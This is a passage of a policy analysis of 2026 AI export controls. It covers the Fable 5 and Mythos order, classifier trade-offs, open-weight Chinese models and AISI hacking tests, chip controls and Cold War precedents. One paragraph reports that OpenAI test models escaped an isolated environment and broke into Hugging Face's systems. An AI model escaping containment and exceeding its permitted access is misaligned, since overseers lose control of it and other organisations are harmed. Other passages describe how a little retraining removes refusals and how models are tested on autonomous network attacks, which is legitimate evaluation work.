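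The episode was too short to show what a long ban would do. A security team with a month's worth of known flaws to repair can manage without its best tool for finding more, but after a year it would run out of flaws to repair. The gap between attackers and defenders would also widen as attackers got better models. The public also cannot tell whether the order denied its intended targets anything. If a Chinese group was using Mythos, the order may have cut it off within hours, which no encryption rule could do to someone who already had a copy of PGP. Without evidence of that access, the order could have denied attackers anything from nothing to a powerful weapon.

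### A stricter filter

The most lasting known harm to defenders comes from a change to Fable 5. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This admission is credible because Anthropic has an interest in presenting its safeguards as strong, but not in exaggerating how much they inconvenience customers. It has not published how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks.

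Fable 5 already blocked a good deal of legitimate work. Anthropic had set its classifiers to stop some requests that were probably harmless so that dangerous ones would be less likely to get through. This safety margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to the open letter, security specialists had joked about the model's strictness on launch day.

When attackers are a small minority of users, such a filter mostly stops innocent people. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 100 of every million coding requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would stop 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Security work suffers most, because a defender's request to examine a flaw can look the same as an attacker's.

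Two arrangements reduce the harm. When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so the user gets a weaker answer rather than none. Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals with a legitimate purpose use its models without some of the safeguards. Like the special certificates that gave banks strong encryption in export browsers, the program favors established firms, which can prove who they are more easily than the self-taught outsiders who find many flaws.

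The order probably caused the change. Anthropic adjusts its classifiers regularly and might have blocked the technique eventually, but Amodei had seen no need to withdraw the model over it. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* predicts that the new restrictions will make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Stamos and others feared that companies would also strip useful security abilities from future models to avoid a similar order. In the 1990s, American software companies similarly weakened products in advance to avoid trouble over export licences.

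### The lawsuit and government reviews

Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reported. It had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also claimed that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive, TechSpot reports. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which weakened the case for an urgent ruling, and no court is known to have decided whether remote use of a model is an export. Similarly, the government loosened its encryption rules before the appeals court could issue a final ruling in Bernstein's case.

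On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had carried out the consultation that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, and whether it had checked other models for the same ability. At the July hearing Kessler acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order, but argued that an "is informed" letter did not need such a review.

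Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report serious bypasses quickly. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would consider how much the bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right.

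The executive order's review system is voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order. On 26 June one of Anthropic's rivals announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions on Anthropic but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic had supported a power to block unsafe releases, provided Congress wrote it into law with clear standards.

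The order also raised concern abroad about depending on American AI. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls it can unplug it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order to American control of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe, though an ally, built its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski expect other countries to try to build their own AI in the same way, but doubt that many can afford to train the most advanced models.

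They also argue that regulators focus too much on the release of models and too little on their use inside the companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped what it thought was an isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Requiring a licence for foreign users would not have prevented that, because the models were running inside an American company.

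## Open-weight models and China's draft export limits

OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers publish and download open-weight models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide, but nobody can do that to an open-weight model, because anyone may hold a copy. The effect of a US limit on a served model therefore depends on how good the downloadable models are.

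### Copying, training and running a model

Model weights are files that are easy to copy, so a company that publishes them cannot get them back, just as nobody could recall PGP after its release in June 1991. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that this takes a few dozen examples and a few minutes of retraining.

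One programmer and some volunteers wrote PGP, but only a few companies can train the largest AI models, partly because training needs so many specialised chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training leading models is growing two to three and a half times a year, and say that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running them. If the few companies that can train these models stopped publishing weights, volunteers could not train replacements.

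The largest models also need a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Wen Zhou (2026) reports in *Moonshot's 2.8-Trillion-Parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro Opens Its Weights* that they take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes after compression to 4 bits. Someone with a fast, one-gigabit-per-second home connection could download the full version in about 12 hours, but even the compressed version would fill the memory of 44 high-end consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each.

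This keeps the largest models off home computers, but it does not stop a government or a well-funded gang. Others can rent servers or pay a cloud company to run the model for them. Using advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models from Chinese companies. The same attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But a cloud company can watch what its customers do, so an attacker who wants privacy needs hardware he controls.

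PGP's 128-bit keys were strong enough to last, so someone who had the program in September 1992 did not need a better cipher later. But a downloaded AI model falls further behind each time a better closed one is released. The best measure of foreign availability for AI is therefore the number of months before a downloadable model can do what the best closed model does now.

### What the British and US institutes found

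Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability before Moonshot released the weights. They published their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a week later.

In ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, a model tries to write an exploit for each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The test measures how far the model gets, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. But K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41.

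The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The testers gave each model initial access to the network and a limit of 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process. K3 completed 17 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the leading US models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models finished it in six and seven of ten.

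One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Against a real company, nine failed attempts might well expose the attacker.

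The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores overstate what a member of the public could get from those models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. For an ordinary attacker, the gap between K3 and a US model would therefore be smaller than the difference in scores. The assessment was also preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

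### The gap in months

AISI also measured the gap in time. It matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On the simulated networks it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of just under seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

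AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its set-up to get the most out of them. It gave less weight to the seven-month figure, which came from fewer tests. A more serious limitation is that GLM-5.2 was matched only with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. K3's failure to complete a single exploit in July suggests that open models had not caught up after three months.

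In later results outside hacking, the gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on the test. In early November, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which rates models on more than 17,500 real user sessions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 65.7%, close to Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and above GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The published comparison lists the closed models "with fallback", which probably means a different model answered when safeguards blocked a request. If so, the safeguards may have lowered the closed models' scores.

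### Removing attack material from training

*Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful for cyberattacks by removing cyberattack material from its training data. In principle, this lasts longer than teaching a model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and a little retraining can bring it out. Teaching a model a technique it never learned takes suitable examples and more computing power.

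The removal probably leaves much of the ability in place. Someone who understands how software works can often see how to break it, and Moonshot also trained the new model to be better at programming than K3.

K3.1 Pro is K3 with much further training, so the removal could affect only what that later training taught. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's weights were already public by then under a custom licence. An attacker could start from K3 and add the missing material. The removal also affects everyone who uses K3.1 Pro, including security teams testing their own networks.

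### Announcement No. 48

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government could reduce foreign availability more than Washington can. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Announcement No. 48 (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) includes 23 AI technologies, among them large models, agents and computing clusters. The rest concern medicine and solar power. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence.

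The draft covers a large model if it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or is among the ten most capable in the world. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) attributes these thresholds to Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. K3 and K3.1 Pro both exceed the parameter threshold.

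Whether a particular deal counts as an export depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A ministry spokesperson explained this to Xie and Huang (2026), in *Commerce Ministry Details the Revision of China's Export Catalogue*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua. The answer produces these rules for models above the thresholds:

| How a company supplies the model abroad | Treatment in the draft |
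|---|---|
| Remote use through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| A small version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishing new weights | Automatic licence |
| Installing the model on the company's own cloud servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installing it on a customer's servers abroad | Licence |

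The ministries would ban exports of any model trained on "core data", China's most sensitive data category, and require a licence to export models of any size trained on "important data".

The Chinese draft and the American order of June 2026 are almost opposites. The American order required a licence for remote use of Fable 5, although the weights never left Anthropic's control. The Chinese draft would leave remote use unrestricted and control the transfer of weights, but grant automatic licences for publishing them worldwide. The spokesperson said companies could export almost as soon as they filed the paperwork. In practice, the draft would give officials a record of what is leaving the country and a power they could use more strictly later.

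Part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad, or pass control of its owner to a foreigner. They must name the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. Exports that were already under way on that date must also be registered. Exporters must decide for themselves whether they need to register, according to the ministry's answers in Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Plan to Ban or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026).

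Yuyuan Tantian reported in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". That wording suggests registration already works partly as permission. Registration has not stopped new releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download by 22 October, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

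The hacking provisions are harder to apply. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict technology for finding software flaws with it. The spokesperson justified this by saying that non-state groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure. But a general model can both write malicious code and find flaws, and K3 tried to write exploits when the institutes asked it to. If the ministries counted every such model as malicious-code technology, the ban would cancel the automatic licences for publishing. Defenders also look for flaws every day, and they ran into the same problem with the 2013 controls on intrusion software.

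The comment period closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, so the registration duty should still apply, since it lasts until the new catalogue takes effect.

Beijing has reasons to keep allowing open-weight releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that China cannot match American computing hardware and compensates by publishing models that developers around the world then improve. But in a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) concluded that the government had not decided how to balance them. If it chose control, foreigners would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would gradually become outdated.

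### Do limits on US models help attackers?

Critics argue that limits on American models take tools from defenders while attackers download a substitute. Gomes adds that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users move to places with less oversight. Many developers have already moved to Chinese models. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, processed more text with Chinese models than with American ones for 25 consecutive weeks up to 18 October. The five most used models in the last of those weeks were all Chinese, according to *World's Largest Open-Source AI Model Gets an Update* (Liu, 2026). These figures show that switching is easy, but they exclude direct purchases from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they do not show that Chinese models lead the whole market. By contrast, few people used foreign encryption in the 1990s,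 although it was widely available.

Defenders can download the same open-weight models as attackers, as Hugging Face's response shows, which leaves a gap in the critics' argument. Each side loses the difference between the best closed model it could use and the best open one. Under the June order, that loss fell mainly on defenders, because Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, which was never available to the public, while attackers lost only Fable 5, which had filters.

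Supporters of limits answer that the gap gives defenders time. AISI describes it as a period in which defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. On AISI's figures, limiting a US model could keep a given ability from attackers for roughly four to seven months, or less if they stole the weights or got past the safeguards. Each stronger closed model would start a new period. Project Glasswing used the time this way. Its partners had Mythos Preview from April, and K3 still could not complete an exploit in July.

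The seven-month gap helps defenders only to the extent that they use it to repair flaws. Mozilla repaired Firefox quickly, but open-source maintainers would need almost four more years to patch the flaws Anthropic had already reported to them if they kept to their average pace between May and November. Some of those flaws may never matter, and maintainers could speed up with better tools and more money, but seven months is much too short at the present rate.

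Defenders can do some useful preparation without a powerful model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A hospital can fix those whether or not Washington lets it use Mythos 5. For hidden flaws that only the strongest models find, limiting access to those models helps only if defenders keep access while attackers wait for it. Glasswing met that condition for its partners, but the June order took Mythos 5 away from all of them for two weeks and from the foreign ones for longer.

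## Controls on AI chips and rented computing power

Model weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, so the US government has put more effort into controlling the chips that train and run AI models. Chips are easier to control than files because they have to travel by ship or plane and need a building with a large electricity supply. But a Chinese company could rent American chips in Malaysia without moving them, and no US rule stopped this until November 2026.

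### Few makers and countable goods

Copying an AI chip requires one of the most expensive factories in the world. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make almost all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors. A government with influence over these firms can affect most of the world's supply. By contrast, buyers of encryption in 1999 could choose from hundreds of foreign products.

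The US government also claims authority over chips that never enter the United States. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology can require a US licence.

Inspectors can also count chips, which nobody could have done with copies of PGP. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). US officials suspect that Megaspeed passed chips to China, though nobody has proved where the rest went.

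### From performance limits to country tiers

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the purpose was to limit China's development of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

The first rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, because training a large model spreads the work over thousands of them. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as a banned chip but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and limited calculating power alone. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each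 operation. The main limit for a single chip is 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800.

Nvidia then made the H20, which scores about 2,400. It was the chip equivalent of an export browser, except that a company can partly make up for weak chips by buying more, while nobody can make a 40-bit key stronger by using several of them.

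In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025. Sending advanced chips anywhere in the world would have required a licence or an exception. Close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, qualified for the most generous exception, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, stayed barred. Most others, including Poland, Israel and Switzerland, had a national limit of about 50,000 top chips until the end of 2027, though approved companies could import more.

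The Diffusion Rule also created the first US export category for model weights. It covered closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and left out open-weight models. China's ministries put the same number in their October 2026 draft. Nvidia and several governments objected to the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

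### Changing policy on sales to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped them. It allowed them again in July, but Beijing then restricted purchases of the chip. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip that calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

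The Federal Register notice capped each product's shipments to China at half its shipments to American customers and required the Chinese buyer to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips to go to China. But the shipments stalled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

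### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent one abroad. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS's earlier opinions on cloud software also covered rented computing power. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that loans to data-centre companies in Asia and the Pacific grew from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion, partly because Chinese firms wanted to rent there.

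BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, bases its licence requirement on the chip and who will use it. That gives it a firmer legal basis than the June order on Fable 5, which treated use of a served model as an export. The rule applies to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (called "restricted customers" in the table). According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), there are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

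| Situation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Sending advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere, that the exporter knows will provide restricted customers with more than 12 million TPP | Licence, with case-by-case review |
| A data centre that starts providing this much later | Licence for its owner or operator |
| A data centre that already provided this much before the rule | Licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or possible future export restrictions |
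| Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Exempt from the data-centre licence |
| Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, whoever the customers are |
| The same, for a company with a US headquarters or parent | Exempt if the exporter files regular reports |

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. Running at full speed, they would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the limit affects customers much smaller than those training the leading models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they are networked to work as one. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would be useful for running models or experiments, but a large training run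 needs fast links between chips.

The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use foreign factories. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including the unused category for model weights.

BIS put the rule into force before asking for comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. In 2015, it asked for comments on its intrusion-software rule first. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release, so BIS may not have controlled the text. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the *Wall Street Journal* that their role showed Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

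### How many chips China has

Smuggling is the main evidence against the chip controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It reached this figure in two ways:

1. It added up the chips that indictments and press reports described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it on the assumption that about a quarter of all smuggling becomes public.
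2. It multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for buyers who did not use the market.

The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The assumption that a quarter of smuggling becomes public matters most and has the least support, since Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion. The China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, but it used figures from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose method Epoch AI also borrowed. The agreement between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

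Even so, smuggling has not come close to cancelling the controls. Epoch AI estimates that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so smuggled chips made up about a third of its total. That total was only 8 or 9% of the world's AI computing power, and would be about 13% if smuggling were at the top of the range. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses trade records, similarly estimates that about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, including chips made there, and 72% to the United States. Neither figure includes chips that China rents abroad.

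China's own factories cannot yet make up for the restricted supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100.

How much of this gap the controls caused depends on what China would otherwise have bought. IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if it sold China no chips and nobody smuggled any. It estimated that the ratio would fall below four if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its newer chips. The first figure is unrealistic because smuggling did happen, but the difference between the two suggests that the controls have a large effect on the gap.

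Chip controls have much less effect on an attacker who only wants to run a model. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit in the memory of 18 H100s, and smugglers have moved thousands at a time. A Chinese intelligence service can certainly get enough chips to run a hacking model. The controls can limit how many copies it runs at once and, more importantly, how quickly Chinese companies can train a better model.

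### Chips, money and talent

Chinese AI companies also have less money than American ones. The six leading firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. But money was probably not the main limit on their chip purchases. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the April 2025 ban, for computing power equal to about 220,000 H100s. That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $18,000 for the newer servers in the largest smuggling case, before the smugglers' markup. The comparison exaggerates how much extra they paid, because the H20 had a lot of memory for its speed, which made it good at running models. Still, companies that pay such prices want more chips than they can get.

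A shortage of talent is an even less likely explanation. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that nearly half the leading researchers at a major AI conference in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Many of them work in the United States, but China still has plenty of skilled engineers.

Chinese developers have also said that a shortage of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge partly to having less computing power than its closed rivals. Such remarks give a company an excuse for its shortcomings, but a company that wants American chips has little reason to tell Washington that its controls work. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production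 Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

China's chip shortage has not produced an equally large gap between models. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022, but the best Chinese open-weight models trailed by only four to seven months in the British AI Security Institute's hacking tests. Followers need less computing power than the leader because they can learn from published research and from a leading model's answers. The controls seem to have delayed Chinese models by months rather than years, and the chip shortage probably accounts for more of that delay than money or talent does.

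### Who pays for the controls

Unlike encryption, an AI chip does not protect its owner directly, and most defenders use models that run on somebody else's computers and never buy a chip. A hospital in Malaysia can still use an American model over the internet, and American cloud companies are exempt from the licence requirement for chips in Malaysia. The hospital would have more trouble if it wanted a local provider, perhaps because patient records had to stay under Malaysian control or the Fable 5 shutdown had made it wary of American services.

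The Diffusion Rule's limits would have affected allies such as Poland more directly, but nobody enforced them. The limits look generous for security work. 50,000 H100s could run more than 2,700 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 18 chips per copy. The limits would have hurt countries that wanted to train large models or build a cloud industry more than those that wanted to scan their software for flaws.

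Defenders in China lose more. A Chinese hospital or software company is not the intended target, but the November rule applies to customers based on where they are headquartered. According to its summary, the rule exempts an online shop's recommendation system but not a security team looking for flaws in the shop's software. These defenders can still use Chinese models, so their loss is the difference between those models and what they would have had with more chips.

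The reported costs of the November rule so far are financial. Faisal counts four loans worth $7.8 billion that banks and funds have delayed or are reconsidering, though nobody has reported a cancelled project. In one case, a private credit fund stepped back from lending $300 million for Nvidia chips in a Thai data centre expected to serve the Chinese company Tencent, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Neither report mentions a defender who lost protection, but it is too early to tell whether any will, because a data centre that loses its loan now might not have opened until 2027 or 2028.

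American sellers have also lost money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after the H20 ban, mostly for chips it could no longer sell to China. Like the lost encryption sales of the 1990s, this loss harmed a seller, not defenders.

The controls may even help some defenders. When chips are scarce, each one sold to a buyer in China leaves one fewer for American buyers, whereas selling another copy of an encryption program takes nothing from other customers. The January 2026 rule addressed this by requiring sellers to show that exports to China would not use factory capacity needed for American orders.

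### The record of CoCom

Supporters and critics of chip controls both cite CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies used it to restrict technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom had 17 members by the end, and any member could veto another's sale.

Supporters of export controls point out that Soviet computing fell far behind. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, and the copies appeared about seven years after the originals. The KGB also ran a large programme to steal Western technology, which a KGB officer exposed to France in 1981. The Soviet government would hardly have needed such a programme if it could easily have bought the technology.

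Critics reply that a planned economy would have lagged even without an embargo, and that companies evaded the embargo. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers, with control equipment from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. American officials called the damage severe, although Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. A 1987 study by the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985.

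Both readings fit the evidence, because nobody can know how the Soviet Union would have developed if it had been free to buy Western computers. CoCom probably added to a lag that central planning had caused. China is a harder target, since it has competing private companies and the world's largest electronics industry, but far fewer companies make advanced AI chips than made machine tools in the 1980s. The United States can no longer veto its allies' sales, so it has had to press the Netherlands and Japan to limit what they sell to Chinese chipmakers. Bills in the Senate would compel these allies to match US restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

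### Buying time or building a rival

Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls delay dangerous abilities in rival states while American developers and defenders prepare. They can do this despite some smuggling if they keep China's total computing power well below what it would otherwise be. As with limits on models, the delay helps only if defenders use it to repair their systems.

Opponents argue that the controls strengthen the Chinese chipmakers they are meant to hold back. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, lobbied for sales to China, arguing that American competition would hold back Chinese rivals. He had an obvious commercial interest, but Huawei has gained from the restrictions and reportedly expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Beijing can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it cut off supplies of rare earth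 minerals and magnets to the United States. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports a new threat after the November rule.

China would probably have built up its own chip industry even without the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and when Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again in 2025, Beijing discouraged purchases. But the controls have given Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia a strong reason to buy from Huawei and help improve its software.

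Huawei could remain far behind Nvidia despite its higher sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck and estimates that Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. If that is right, China's progress depends more on controls on memory and the machines that make it than on whether Nvidia may sell finished chips to China.

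## Asking researchers to hold back: cryptographers in 1981, AI companies in 2026

Unlike chips, mathematical ideas cannot be stopped at a border. When ideas have worried the US government, it has sometimes asked researchers to hold back. Around 1980 the NSA asked university cryptographers to let it read their papers before publication. In late 2026, according to press reports, it asked AI companies to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption.

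### The NSA and the universities, 1977 to 1981

Until the mid-1970s, government agencies and their contractors did almost all serious American work on cryptography, in secret. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA in 1977. That July, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' institute that published many of the new papers. He warned that its members might be breaking the munitions export rules by publishing on cryptography and discussing it at a symposium open to foreigners. Meyer wrote as a private member and did not mention his employer. The NSA denied being behind the letter, and the Senate intelligence committee later accepted that he had acted on his own.

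The letter had an effect for a few months. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented his students' papers at the symposium himself, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. MIT waited until its lawyers cleared the RSA paper later that year before mailing it to thousands of *Scientific American* readers who had asked for it.

In April 1978 the government used a stronger power, a 1951 law that lets it forbid inventors, under threat of prison, to disclose what is in their patent applications. It issued secrecy orders to George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and to a group in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai, who had invented a voice scrambler. After protests from the press and Davida's university, the government lifted his order in June and Nicolai's in October.

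Compulsion also looked legally weak. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that requiring scientists to get a licence before publishing on cryptography would be unconstitutional. Daniel Bernstein won on that argument before an appeals panel 21 years later. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, turned to persuasion. In a rare public speech in January 1979, he warned that unrestricted publication could make it harder both to intercept foreign messages and to protect American ones.

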